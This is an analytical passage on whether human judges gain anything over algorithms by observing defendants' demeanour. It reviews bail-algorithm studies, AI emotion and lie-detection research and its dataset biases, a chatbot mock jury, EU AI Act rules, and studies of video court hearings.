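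The judges differed partly in how they used details in the pretrial report that the algorithm ignores. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat to others or as having another aggravating factor, even though those flags did predict misconduct.

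The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing in which someone else, out on bail, was accused of homicide or a similarly violent crime, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford to pay, and less weight on race. In the court records, the better judges ordered addiction treatment or pretrial supervision more often and set cash bail less often.

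Those conditions make the result harder to interpret. If a judge sends a man to drug treatment and he then turns up for court, the treatment may have worked. In that case the judge changed the man's behaviour rather than predicting it better, and the study can't fully separate the two. The difference matters for the argument about what judges can see, though it may not matter to a court.

None of the useful information on this list is about demeanour. A probation officer can record an addiction, a diagnosis or an income and enter it into a program. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the better judges' information to the algorithm.

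The hearings in this city also gave the judges very little to observe. The judges generally decided from the written report before speaking to anyone. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Most of these overrides were therefore based on the report rather than on meeting the defendant. The 90 percent figure is good evidence against letting the average bail judge use a written report to override an algorithm, but it doesn't show that meeting a defendant is useless.

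The better group cut misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, but how its members generally used the report explains almost none of that reduction. They may have combined facts in ways that the researchers' coding missed, or read the detailed description of the charge more carefully. A few may have changed their minds during the video call. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

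### Reading the magistrates' reasons in Houston

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, read what judges wrote about the decisions that the data couldn't explain. They studied 22,361 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, one of 21 magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and a secured bond, which requires money. 17.5 percent of defendants got a personal bond.

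The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's rulings with decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger and whether they have more than one earlier warrant. Many trees can fit a magistrate's rulings about equally well, so the researchers collected all the good ones, more than a thousand for some magistrates. They called a ruling "unexplainable" if all of those trees got it wrong.

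Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings were unexplainable in this sense, and about 18 percent were overall. If demeanour affects rulings, the effect should appear in these cases, because the recorded facts don't account for the magistrate's decision.

Manchanda and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found an ordinary reason every time. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside Harris County. The rest depended on details of the offence that the database doesn't record. For instance, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One, who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, got a personal bond. The other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, did not.

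The article describes all 100 cases as "noise", but in a different sense from ε in this discussion. To a researcher, a fact missing from the database is noise. But the magistrate had a good reason to treat the second man as more dangerous, so that man's violence belongs in U. Only the clerical errors are noise in both senses, and they are faults in the data rather than in the magistrate's judgement.

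The Houston records partly support the case against deciding from a database, because magistrates do learn relevant things that the data omit. But nearly all of what they learned was information that someone had told them or written down. A program that could read the police account and check records in other counties would have most of it.

In a less clear-cut example, a defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and promised to attend this time. The magistrate wrote this down and gave him a personal bond. Jail records could show whether he had been in custody, but his promise was useful only if he meant it. Perhaps the magistrate believed him partly because of how he spoke.

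None of the 100 sets of written reasons mentions demeanour, which is some evidence that it didn't decide those cases. The evidence isn't strong, because a magistrate has to give reasons that will survive a challenge, and "he seemed sorry" is a weaker reason than an earlier conviction. The legal staff whom Ludwig and Mullainathan interviewed also didn't mention most features of a defendant's appearance.

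The researchers set aside the unexplainable rulings, which no good tree could match, and then fitted a single small tree to each magistrate. These trees matched between 75 and 100 percent of the remaining rulings, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Leaving out the unexplainable rulings makes the magistrates look more mechanical than they are. When those rulings were included, the best trees matched between about 60 and 99 percent.

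### The same facts before a different magistrate

Manchanda and colleagues also matched each case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The results were the same 76 percent of the time when one magistrate decided both cases, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did.

This comparison partly separates differences between the defendants from differences between the magistrates. Two defendants who look alike in the data may differ in many ways that the data omit, including how they came across. But if the matches are equally close and the magistrates hear similar mixes of people, those hidden differences should reduce a magistrate's agreement with their own other decisions about as much as their agreement with a colleague's. The gap of 21 points therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the magistrates.

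In some pairs, the disagreement followed a simple rule. The trees for two of the magistrates gave different results in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. A young defendant's chance of going home without paying seems to have depended heavily on which of the two was on duty, and a persuasive manner would need a very large effect to make up for that.

The 55 percent agreement is surprisingly low given how rarely magistrates granted personal bonds. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants without reading any files would agree about 71 percent of the time, because both would usually refuse. Manchanda and colleagues call 55 percent close to random guessing, which would be right if magistrates granted half of all personal bonds. The low figure may partly reflect which cases were compared. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative than either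 figure alone.

The study has no data on whether the defendants later missed court or got arrested, so it can't show which magistrates were right.

### What a direct test would need

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparing judges with algorithms as mixed, and they point out a trade-off between research methods. Experiments can give people and programs the same task, but they leave out much of what a real judge would know. Studies using court data are more realistic, but they bring back the selective-labels problem.

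The studies of real courts described here also do not separate demeanour from other things missing from the data, such as the weather, the lawyers and when the judge last ate. A better test would have bail judges write down a decision from the file, then meet the defendant and decide again. The court would pick at random which of the two decisions takes effect. If meeting defendants helps, the second set of decisions should produce less misconduct at the same release rate. Judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied already do something like the first step, since they normally decide before the hearing.

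The same test would not carry over easily to sentencing, partly because judges may pursue several aims at once when they sentence, as Angelova and colleagues note. The selective-labels problem is also worse. A defendant awaiting trial is usually at home or in jail for months, but someone sent to prison for six years can't reoffend in the community during that time, and prison may change them.

Even complete data on reoffending would answer only part of the question. Suppose a judge hears a man apologise, believes him, and gives him three years where the guidelines suggested four. If the man never offends again, that doesn't show that three years was right, because he might not have reoffended after four either. And if the judge took a year off because a sorry man deserves less punishment, the man's later record can't show whether the reduction was right.

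## Can a machine read tone, expression and posture?

Even if judges learn a great deal from meeting defendants, a program might not be able to learn the same things. Critics of automated sentencing often say that a machine can't read a defendant. They may mean at least three things: that the programs courts use today receive no pictures or sound, that machines couldn't detect nonverbal cues even with pictures and sound, or that machines could detect the cues but not understand them. A camera would fix the lack of input. Experiments can show how well machines detect the cues, but whether machines understand them is partly a question for philosophers.

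### What today's programs receive

The complaint about missing input is correct. Neither COMPAS nor the Malaysian sentencing tool receives the defendant's face or voice.

The same limitation came up on 24 October 2025, when the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill held a mock trial with chatbots as jurors. Law students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant. A librarian transcribed the testimony in real time and gave the text to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*.

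UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes how a jury of three chatbots tried Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old Black student. He had allegedly stood behind a white schoolmate while another student demanded money. The victim described a "menacing" stare, and the prosecutor said Justus had smiled as he boxed the victim in. Justus testified that he never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about a robbery. ChatGPT at first favoured conviction, but after several rounds of discussion all three chatbots voted to acquit. Their stated reason was that his presence and an ambiguous reaction did not prove that he shared the robber's intent.

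Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, based it on a real case in which he had defended a teenager. The judge in that case convicted the teenager quickly, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

*Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok*, by Landymore, reports that the chatbot jury did not impress the audience. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel afterwards, called the idea "absolutely dystopian". She said that jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15, and doubted that a chatbot would ever ask why the case was in a criminal court at all. Others objected that the chatbots couldn't see a witness's body language.

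That is true, but the chatbots would have seen two law students acting. The body language that mattered most to the charge was the stare and the smile at school, and human jurors, like the chatbots, would have had to rely on the victim's description of it.

The acquittal also does not show what difference seeing the witnesses makes. The real judge heard different people testify, and the chatbots decided the case on a legal point about intent that they could take from a transcript.

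### From a movement to a label

In a conventional emotion recognition system, a camera and microphone record the person, and software measures details such as how far the corners of the lips rise, how often the person blinks, where the eyes point and how high the voice is. A model trained on labelled examples then uses these measurements to choose a label, such as "sad" or "deceptive".

Suppose a defendant's lips turn up while the prosecutor describes the crime. Software can measure this movement, which has the standard code "action unit 12", without any information about the defendant. It is harder to tell whether the movement comes from amusement, contempt or nerves, because people make the same face for different reasons.

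Newer general models can take video or sound directly and describe it in words, without having to choose from a short list of emotions. The subtitle of *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) describes this change as a move "From Closed Sets to Open Vocabularies".

These models can be worse than the older software at noticing movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) examined a summary by a model called LLaVA-NeXT-Video of a clip of a woman speaking. The summary described a calm face and "minimal hand gestures", but people who had coded the same clip manually recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex movements of both hands.

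One reason is that the model processes very little of the video. Its developers recommend 16 frames per clip, which for a 28-second clip is one frame every 1.75 seconds. A blink or a glance at the floor can easily fall between two frames. Using more frames takes more memory and time, but that is an engineering problem. The models in this test are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so it would be unwise to base an objection to automated sentencing on machines continuing to miss hand gestures.

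A good score for recognising emotions is hard to interpret because the labels in emotion datasets usually come from people who watched the clips. MELD, a widely used dataset, consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. A good score on MELD means that a model's labels match viewers' judgements of what actors seem to be feeling. This is useful for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the model can identify what a defendant feels.

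Lie detection is a better test, because researchers can often find out independently whether the speaker was lying.

### The courtroom clips of 2015

For years, the most impressive claims about machine lie detection relied on one small set of videos. Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015) gathered 121 clips of 56 people, mostly defendants and witnesses in American trials, for *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*. Their programs were right 60 to 75 percent of the time, more often than people who judged the same material.

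Two people watched the videos and noted the main expression, gaze and hand movement in each clip, and the 2015 programs worked only from those notes and the transcripts. The results were also unstable. One type of model scored 76 percent using facial expressions alone, but 50 percent when it also received the words and hand gestures. Extra information shouldn't normally lower the score that much, so chance and technical choices probably had a large effect on the results.

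The labels are a more serious problem. Nobody knew for certain who was lying, so the researchers relied largely on trial verdicts. If the jury convicted, the researchers generally labelled the defendant's denials and any supporting testimony as lies. They labelled statements as true if courts had later exonerated the speaker.

A verdict shows what the jury believed. If jurors convicted a woman partly because she seemed cold, a program trained on a clip of her would learn to associate coldness with lying, and the test would count it as correct for agreeing with the jury. It could reproduce jurors' mistakes about demeanour and still appear to detect lies accurately.

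With only 121 clips, a score of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. Many speakers appear more than once, so a program can score well by recognising people from its training data, unless researchers put all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set.

Later systems reached 99 percent on these clips. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) suspected that these systems were relying on a bias in the collection, where women are more often labelled as lying. Several of the famous defendants in it are women, such as Jodi Arias. They built a program that guessed each speaker's sex from the video, then labelled all women as lying and all men as truthful.

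This absurd lie detector was right 64.6 percent of the time. A program trained in the normal way on the same measurements was right only 57.4 percent of the time, although it scored higher on the ranking measure used for risk scores (0.693 to 0.593). Leading methods did no better than chance when Mambreyan and colleagues tried them on a dataset without the bias.

Miah and colleagues' results fit that explanation. They compared the courtroom clips with a laboratory collection in which 80 people each recorded two true and two false descriptions of someone they knew. Because each person lied in exactly half of their recordings, recognising the speaker or the speaker's sex doesn't help a program detect lies in that collection. Guessing is about 50 percent accurate on both sets.

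| What the system received | Courtroom clips | Laboratory clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video only, network trained for the task | 82% | 54% |
| Video, sound and words, same type of network | 83% | 60% |
| Transcript only, language model trained for the task | 76% | 68% |
| Transcript only, GPT-4o shown a few examples | 80% | 56% |
| Video only, LLaVA-NeXT-Video with no extra training | 52% | 50% |

Miah and colleagues think that people who lie on instruction can hide the signs, whereas the courtroom lies were unrehearsed. That may explain part of the gap, although a defendant has often had months to prepare. Bias in the courtroom clips seems a simpler explanation for much of it.

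On the laboratory clips, the best system in the table used only the words. In experiments, people also detected lies better from transcripts than from silent video. If most of the useful information is in the words, a program that reads what the defendant said at allocution may not lose much by missing how they said it.

### Unfamiliar speakers and other countries

A court would need a system that works on people and in settings that were not in its training data. *SVC 2025* (2025), which introduced a competition for lie detection systems, reported that earlier work had mostly overlooked how much performance drops when the type of video changes.

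*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of the competition. Teams could train their systems on the courtroom clips, two laboratory-style collections and clips from an American talk show. The organisers then tested the systems on different material, which in the first stage included a British comedy show where celebrities tell unlikely stories about themselves.

Eighteen teams submitted results. In the second stage, the winning system was right 71.35 percent of the time. It first converted facial measurements into sentences, such as one saying that a certain muscle was "clearly active". From these sentences, a language model then estimated how hard the speaker was thinking and whether they were suppressing an emotion.

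The second- and third-placed systems were right about 57 percent of the time, but their F1 scores were 7.69 and 11.31 out of 100. The F1 score falls towards zero when a system almost never correctly identifies one of the two classes, so these systems seem to have given nearly every clip the same answer.

The winner's 71 percent accuracy would be a real improvement on the average person's ability to detect lies if it held up in court. If the system misjudged liars and truth-tellers equally often, a judge who started at even odds should move to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of its answer, compared with 1.17 to 1 for the average person's. But this was the best of 18 attempts, far ahead of the next one, and the competition doesn't show how the system would do on a frightened defendant with years of freedom at stake.

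Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, built a deception detector on top of an emotion recognition model. When they trained and tested it on the same kind of video, it was right 73 percent of the time on game-show clips and 61 to 63 percent on two laboratory collections. When they trained it on two of the three collections and tested it on the third, its accuracy averaged 60 percent.

They also made a new dataset from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim the same identity and only one is telling the truth. A system trained and tested on the same country's version was right 62.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 57.7 percent when it was tested on another country's version.

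Huang and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation, but two-thirds of the clips are lies, so answering "lie" every time would be right 66.7 percent of the time. None of the 16 combinations of training and test country reached that figure. A system that wrongly clears too many liars can score below it and still pick up some real signal, but these results are a poor basis for sentencing. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian collections have only 66 and 51 clips, so it is unclear how much accuracy falls across cultures.

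These tests are about detecting false statements, not remorse. A sentencing judge may want to know whether a defendant who admits everything is sorry. A system would need examples of sincere and insincere remorse to learn the difference, and nobody has a reliable way to label them.

Some newer systems also explain their answers. DecepGPT lists visual and vocal cues, then gives its reasoning and conclusion. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a training set of 2,320 videos with similar explanations, which AI models drafted with human help. These explanations give a defence lawyer something specific to challenge, such as a reported gesture that never happened, but they could also make a weak guess more convincing to a judge.

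Miah and colleagues found that asking language models for reasons lowered their accuracy on the courtroom clips. The reasons they gave resembled common beliefs about liars. One model called 16 laboratory speakers deceptive because they were vague, but 11 of them were telling the truth. Models also tended to treat "um" and "uh" as signs of lying. The models learned from human writing, which may explain why they repeat some human mistakes about nervous people.

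### Does understanding require feeling?

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that better engineering won't solve the problem. She accepts that machines may be good at capturing facial expressions, even very brief ones, but she objects to inferring feelings from them.

Paar argues that we can't properly test whether a machine reads emotions correctly. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so judges and machines both have to infer them from outward signs. To measure how often a machine is right, researchers would need a "ground truth", an independent record of what each person felt. They usually get one by asking people, but a defendant who wants a shorter sentence has an obvious reason to say he is sorry even if he isn't.

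Paar also thinks that a judge can interpret a defendant's manner and understand his motives because the judge knows from experience what it is like to be ashamed or afraid. She argues that a machine has no such experience and can at most recognise or imitate the outward signs. She compares this with Thomas Nagel's argument that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, because we aren't bats.

The missing ground truth is a good reason to distrust a machine that reports "genuine remorse, 83 percent", but it applies equally to a judge who reports genuine remorse without a number. Paar acknowledges that humans are bad at decoding emotions and rightly says this makes the machine harder to evaluate. It also leaves no benchmark for showing that judges do better. If nobody can check either reading, the argument supports giving less weight to demeanour, whether a judge or a machine reads it.

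A machine could also prove useful for predicting reoffending, which researchers can check, even if nobody could ever establish what the person was feeling.

The argument from experience depends on what "understanding" means. If it means knowing what remorse feels like, a machine that feels nothing doesn't understand it. But a judge can often recognise a state without having been in it. A psychiatrist who has never been psychotic can diagnose psychosis, and a person can learn which calls bats make when they are in distress. Nagel's argument is about what the experience is like for the bat, not whether an observer can tell when the bat is having it.

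Shared experience can also mislead. A judge who would weep in the defendant's place may take a dry-eyed apology as a sign of indifference. A machine trained mostly on one group of people could misread everyone else in the same way.

Philosophers also disagree about whether language models understand anything. Matthew Kotzen, who chairs UNC's philosophy department and spoke after the mock trial, said it was "dramatically unsettled" whether they have beliefs about the world or just predict the next word. He noted that some of the chatbots had called themselves undecided while giving confidence scores of about 0.55. If that number meant a 55 percent chance of guilt, they should have answered "not guilty", because it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. UNC School of Law reports this as a sign that the systems may not understand the standard they were applying. This is decent evidence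 that those systems failed, but it doesn't suggest that the ability to feel would have prevented the failure.

Another reason for wanting a judge with feelings has little to do with accuracy. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti argues that jurors should imagine themselves in the defendant's position and feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person. A machine could classify every expression correctly and still not do this. Whether a defendant is entitled to a judge who does is a moral question that can't be settled by improving lie detection scores.

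### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition more than most uses of AI, but it doesn't ban it from courtrooms. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Act's preamble, the main reasons for the ban are that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes the systems unreliable, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching.

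Both grounds apply at least as strongly to a defendant awaiting sentence. European employers currently may not use software to judge whether a worker looks sorry for being late, but the Act leaves room for courts to use it when deciding how long to imprison a defendant.

The Act classes the emotion recognition it permits as "high-risk", so from December 2027 developers of these systems will have the same duties as the makers of other high-risk systems. Anyone who uses such a system must also tell the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations.

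The definition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that only detects a smile falls outside it, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. A program that looks for remorse in a written transcript also seems to fall outside it, but could still count as high-risk because it helps a court assess facts.

The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools used by police and migration authorities as high-risk, where other law permits their use. It does not separately list lie detectors used in sentencing courts, but one that analysed the defendant's face or voice would probably still count as high-risk, either as emotion recognition or as a tool for judges.

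### Adding a camera

Eric Muller, a UNC law professor who watched the mock trial, predicted in a post quoted by Landymore that developers would answer the complaint about body language with "We'll give them a video feed." He was warning that technology companies treat every objection as a fault to repair.

A video feed would give the program data on the defendant's demeanour, but its effect on the sentence would depend on what the designers trained the program to predict. If they trained it to predict reoffending, and demeanour turned out to be a very weak predictor, a well-built program would give the video almost no weight.

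A program trained on past sentences, as the Malaysian tool was, would learn how judges have reacted to faces and voices. Judges may have reacted sometimes to real remorse and sometimes, as Ludwig and Mullainathan's mugshot study suggests, to a scruffy or thin face. The program would apply the same pattern to new defendants.

Designers could instead feed the output of an existing emotion or lie detector into the sentencing program. The better recent systems are wrong about three or four times in ten on unfamiliar material, and nobody knows how often they misjudge remorse. A program that misread flat voices would also harm more defendants than one judge with the same fault, because it would repeat the error in every court that used it.

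A machine that sentences without video can't take into account the remorse in a defendant's shaking voice. Adding video could lead it to give a longer sentence to an autistic man who is just as sorry, because his voice didn't shake.

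## What is lost when the judge and the defendant do not meet?

Video hearings offer a partial test of what is lost, because the defendant stays in a cell or a police station and the judge sees him on a screen. The Appeal's *Video Hearings* dates the practice to Illinois in 1972 and reports that by 2002 more than half of American states allowed video in some type of criminal proceeding. A human judge still decides these cases, so any change in results isn't due to automated judgement. The test is imperfect because the judge still sees the defendant's face and hears his voice.

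Decisions made on paper would be a closer match for a program that works from a file. England's single-magistrate procedure for minor offences works this way, but defendants can ask for a hearing instead, and those who ask probably differ from those who don't. That makes it hard to tell what the hearing changes, so most of the useful evidence comes from video hearings.

### Higher bail in Chicago

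On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began holding most felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television. The defendant stayed in the courthouse basement and the judge saw him on a monitor. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) studied 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 in *Efficiency and Cost* to find out what difference this made. Bowman had brought a lawsuit against the video hearings, so he was not neutral, but the data came from the court's own records.

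The researchers calculated the average inflation-adjusted bail for each of the 204 months. They then fitted a trend and checked whether bail jumped above or below it when the cameras arrived. Average bail rose by about $21,000, or 51 percent, and stayed high. Bail for armed robbery rose by 58 percent and for residential burglary by 90 percent.

Homicide and serious sexual assault cases kept their live hearings, so they show roughly what would have happened without the cameras. Average bail in those cases rose by 13 percent, but this could easily be chance. Going by the margin of error in the article, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 31 percent. The comparison is also loose because these cases made up less than 3 percent of the total and their bail was already more than ten times as high. Even so, a county-wide turn towards harshness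 could explain the result only if it had little effect on bail for the most serious crimes.

The new video hearings in Chicago probably did raise bail, but they differed from the old ones in several ways. The picture was black and white, with such poor contrast that dark-skinned defendants were particularly hard to see. To watch the judge, a defendant had to look at a monitor and away from the camera, which made him seem to avoid the judge's eyes. Chief Justice Roberts gave a brief break in eye contact as an example of what judges notice, and the position of the camera could make one appear to happen.

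The defendants also had very little help from a lawyer. An investigator spent a few seconds with each of them at the front of the holding pen and filled in a chart, which a public defender who had never met the defendant read out in court. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment elsewhere in which every defendant appeared by video and researchers provided lawyers for some of them, chosen at random. The defendants with lawyers were more likely to have their bail reduced or to go home without paying, so a lawyer can change the result even when the judge's view of the defendant is no better.

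The hearings were also short, at about 30 seconds each. Haste seems less likely to explain a jump in June 1999, because the county had already moved Chicago's bail hearings into a single busy court in late 1998. But observers timed the hearings only years later, so nobody knows whether the cameras made them shorter. Selection of cases is the least likely cause, because the order covered nearly all felonies and defendants didn't get to choose.

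Thirty seconds is too little time to learn much from anyone's demeanour, even in person. The study shows that judges became harsher, but it can't show whether they became less accurate, because it didn't track which defendants missed court. As the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* points out, the study covered only felonies and the amount of bail, leaving out other conditions of release. The county went back to live hearings in December 2008, but the data end a year earlier, so they can't show whether bail came down again.

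Laboratory studies can better separate the effect of the screen from the effects of a shorter hearing or separation from a lawyer. Diamond and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors rated child witnesses who testified in person as more honest, accurate and intelligent than those who testified on closed-circuit television. This suggests that a screen alone can make people less believable. It doesn't show that the jurors could tell which children were honest, because testifying in person may make liars more believable too.

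### The London virtual court

A pilot scheme in London in 2009 and 2010 let defendants make their first appearance before a magistrates' court by video, from the police station where officers had charged them. In *Virtual Court pilot Outcome evaluation*, Terry, Johnson and Thompson (2010) compared 1,592 of these cases, from January to April 2010, with cases in the rest of London. Unlike the Chicago study, theirs covers sentences.

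| | Virtual court cases | Rest of London |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea at the first hearing | 75% | 72% |
| Immediate custody | 10% | 7% |
| Community penalty | 14% | 17% |
| Defendant had a lawyer | 54% | 72% (estimate) |
| Defendant missed the first hearing | 1% | 5% |

The difference in pleas mostly disappears when the virtual cases are compared with the ordinary courts of the pilot area, where 74 percent of defendants pleaded guilty. The remaining difference of one percentage point could easily be chance, since the comparison included only about 1,000 virtual cases. The Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Justice Online Wiki*, a University of Exeter summary that includes the pilot, says some evidence suggests that defendants are more likely to plead guilty when they appear virtually, but this pilot gives that idea very little support.

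The difference in custody is harder to dismiss, since it appeared across different types of offence, but there is good reason to doubt that appearing on screen caused it. The pilot covered first hearings, and only 30 percent of the virtual cases reached a sentence at that stage. Many of the other defendants may well have been in an ordinary courtroom when they were sentenced.

The choice of cases could also explain the gap. Police stations sent between about 3 and 23 percent of their cases to the virtual court, and the evaluators couldn't take account of criminal records. If the police sent more people with long records, more defendants would have gone to prison even without video. Some police officers also said that Camberwell Green, the London court that ran the pilot, was known for strict sentencing. If it was stricter than the 25 courts it was compared with, it would have sent more people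 to prison with or without video.

Fewer defendants had a lawyer, even though legal aid was free to everyone in the pilot. Some solicitors couldn't reach the police station in time, and some defendants wanted to get the hearing over with. This may have affected sentences, because a lawyer usually knows better than the defendant which facts might persuade a court to be lenient. The lack of lawyers had less effect on pleas. In the virtual court, 78 percent of unrepresented defendants pleaded guilty, compared with 74 percent of those with lawyers. Even if not having a lawyer caused that whole difference, raising representation from 54 to 72 percent would have lowered the guilty plea rate by less than one point.

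The court allowed 15 minutes for each case, which is long by Chicago's standards, but some magistrates still worried about "hasty justice". Some magistrates and judges also found it harder to impose the court's authority on someone who wasn't there, and thought that defendants took the process less seriously. These last two complaints are about what the defendant sees, which may be a small picture of a courtroom on a police station wall, whereas most discussion of demeanour is about what the judge can see.

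### Remote hearings since 2020

The pandemic forced courts to use video much more. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) studied 801,521 arrests made in the state in 2020. California's 58 county courts adopted and dropped remote hearings at different times, mostly in response to the virus, so PPIC could compare arrests made while a county's remote policy was in force with arrests made while it wasn't, adjusting for changes that affected the whole state in a given month.

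The results were in the opposite direction from Chicago's. When a remote policy was in force, an arrest was 1.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a conviction within six months. People convicted of misdemeanours were 2.1 points less likely to go to jail, and more of them got probation or a fine. Felony sentences shifted slightly from state prison to local jail, mainly among Black defendants, whose chance of a prison sentence fell from 26.6 to 22.8 percent.

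These figures are based on the policy on the day of the arrest, not on how each hearing was held. Courts that answered a survey said they used video most for the first appearance of people held in jail, so someone could have appeared remotely at first and in person for the sentence. PPIC argues that mixing the two kinds of hearing makes the effect look smaller than it was. That is right if remote hearings caused the differences, but the six-month limit also matters, because a case that took eight months is counted as having no conviction. If remote policies changed which cases finished in time, the average sentence could have fallen without any judge becoming more lenient. The study also can't separate the effect of the screen from the effects of hearing length or access to a lawyer.

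Hemrajani and Hobert (2026), in *Judging at a Distance*, collected every traffic case heard in three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2020 and found that judges dismissed charges less often when the hearing took place by video. The disadvantage shrank when everyone involved in a case used the same technology, which suggests that unequal equipment or skill in using it was part of the cause. If the only problem were that judges can't read people through a screen, using the same technology shouldn't have helped much. However, traffic cases differ greatly from prison sentencing, and few motorists need to convince a judge of their remorse.

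An emergency law passed in March 2020 let federal judges take guilty pleas and pass sentence by video if the defendant agreed. For *The Criminal "CourtZoom"*, Ray (2025) interviewed judges in northern Georgia about the remote hearings they held between then and May 2021. They valued the flexibility but overwhelmingly thought that criminal cases belonged in a physical courtroom because so much was at stake. These are the preferences of one group of experienced judges, not evidence that their remote sentences were worse.

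Meeting the defendant can evidently affect what a court does, but not always in the same direction, and the studies can't show how much of the change comes from not seeing the defendant's manner. A poor connection or an absent lawyer might do more harm. Automated sentencing wouldn't necessarily have those problems, since a program could wait until the lawyer was present.

### Feeling heard

Defendants may lose something even if the sentence is the same. Research on procedural justice examines how people judge the way an authority reached its decision, apart from whether they liked the result. Its central claim is that people more readily accept a decision, even an unfavourable one, if they had a chance to speak and the authority treated them with respect.

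This could affect crime as well as feelings. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, rely on the psychologist Tom Tyler's argument in *Why People Obey the Law* that people obey partly because they regard the legal process as fair. On this view, a defendant who leaves court feeling ignored is more likely to offend again, so a hearing could reduce crime even if the judge learned nothing from it. A program trained to predict reoffending from past cases would not capture that benefit, because everyone in its data had a hearing.

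The evidence that fair treatment makes people more likely to obey the law is limited. Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about how often they broke everyday laws. People who thought the authorities were fair reported obeying the law more, but people who already respect the law may also be more likely to see a judge as fair. Minor offences such as illegal parking are also a poor guide to serious crimes such as armed robbery. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some defendants a longer conversation with the judge, keep sentences comparable between the groups, and count new arrests in each.

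Good behaviour does not always depend on feeling respected. In the London pilot, defendants missed far fewer first hearings, even though some magistrates thought defendants took the process less seriously. This was probably because the hearings happened sooner. Of the virtual hearings, 57 percent took place on the day of the charge, compared with 12 percent elsewhere.

Valuing a hearing for the compliance it produces is also uncomfortable. A polite judge who listens carefully and then imposes an unjust sentence may meet less resistance than a rude judge whose sentence is fair. Feeling heard benefits the defendant, but it doesn't show that the sentence was fair.

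### What allocution does

Allocution is a defendant's main chance to be heard at sentencing. Burger-Caplan (2024) points out in *Time of Desperation* that it is the only chance many defendants get to address the court, because they pleaded guilty or chose not to testify.

The fullest evidence on how judges use allocution comes from *Last Words*, a 2014 survey of federal trial judges by Mark Bennett, a federal judge, and Ira Robbins, a law professor. *Excellent Article on Federal Judges' Views of Allocutions* (2014) excerpts it at length. About 500 of 677 active judges replied to the survey, according to *Allocution versus the Predisposition of a Judge*, an article on a law firm's website. The same article says that defendants who gave successful allocutions all convinced the judge that they were sincere and truly sorry.

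Burger-Caplan reports from a survey of federal judges that allocution can significantly affect a sentence "for better or worse". *Allocution versus the Predisposition of a Judge* is aimed at defence lawyers who have watched a client ruin a good argument by speaking. A defendant who blames his victim, or whose apology sounds rehearsed, might have done better if the judge had only read the file.

The survey is good evidence that judges think allocution matters to them, but weaker evidence of how much allocution changes sentences, since judges may not know what sways them. It also can't separate the effect of a defendant's words from that of his manner. Judges most want to find sincerity in an allocution, but in lie-detection research people are barely better than chance at recognising it in strangers.

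A federal judge makes a different case in *Conversations of a Lifetime*, an article about talking with defendants at sentencing. The judge writes that a defendant's allocution "animates his circumstances" in a way that the pre-sentence report can't. The exchange also lets the judge speak directly to him and get to know his history and character. This account depends less on spotting a fake apology. A report might record that a man's mother died when he was twelve, and he might explain that he then brought up his two brothers. His explanation is useful to a judge whether or not his voice shakes, and a transcript would preserve it.

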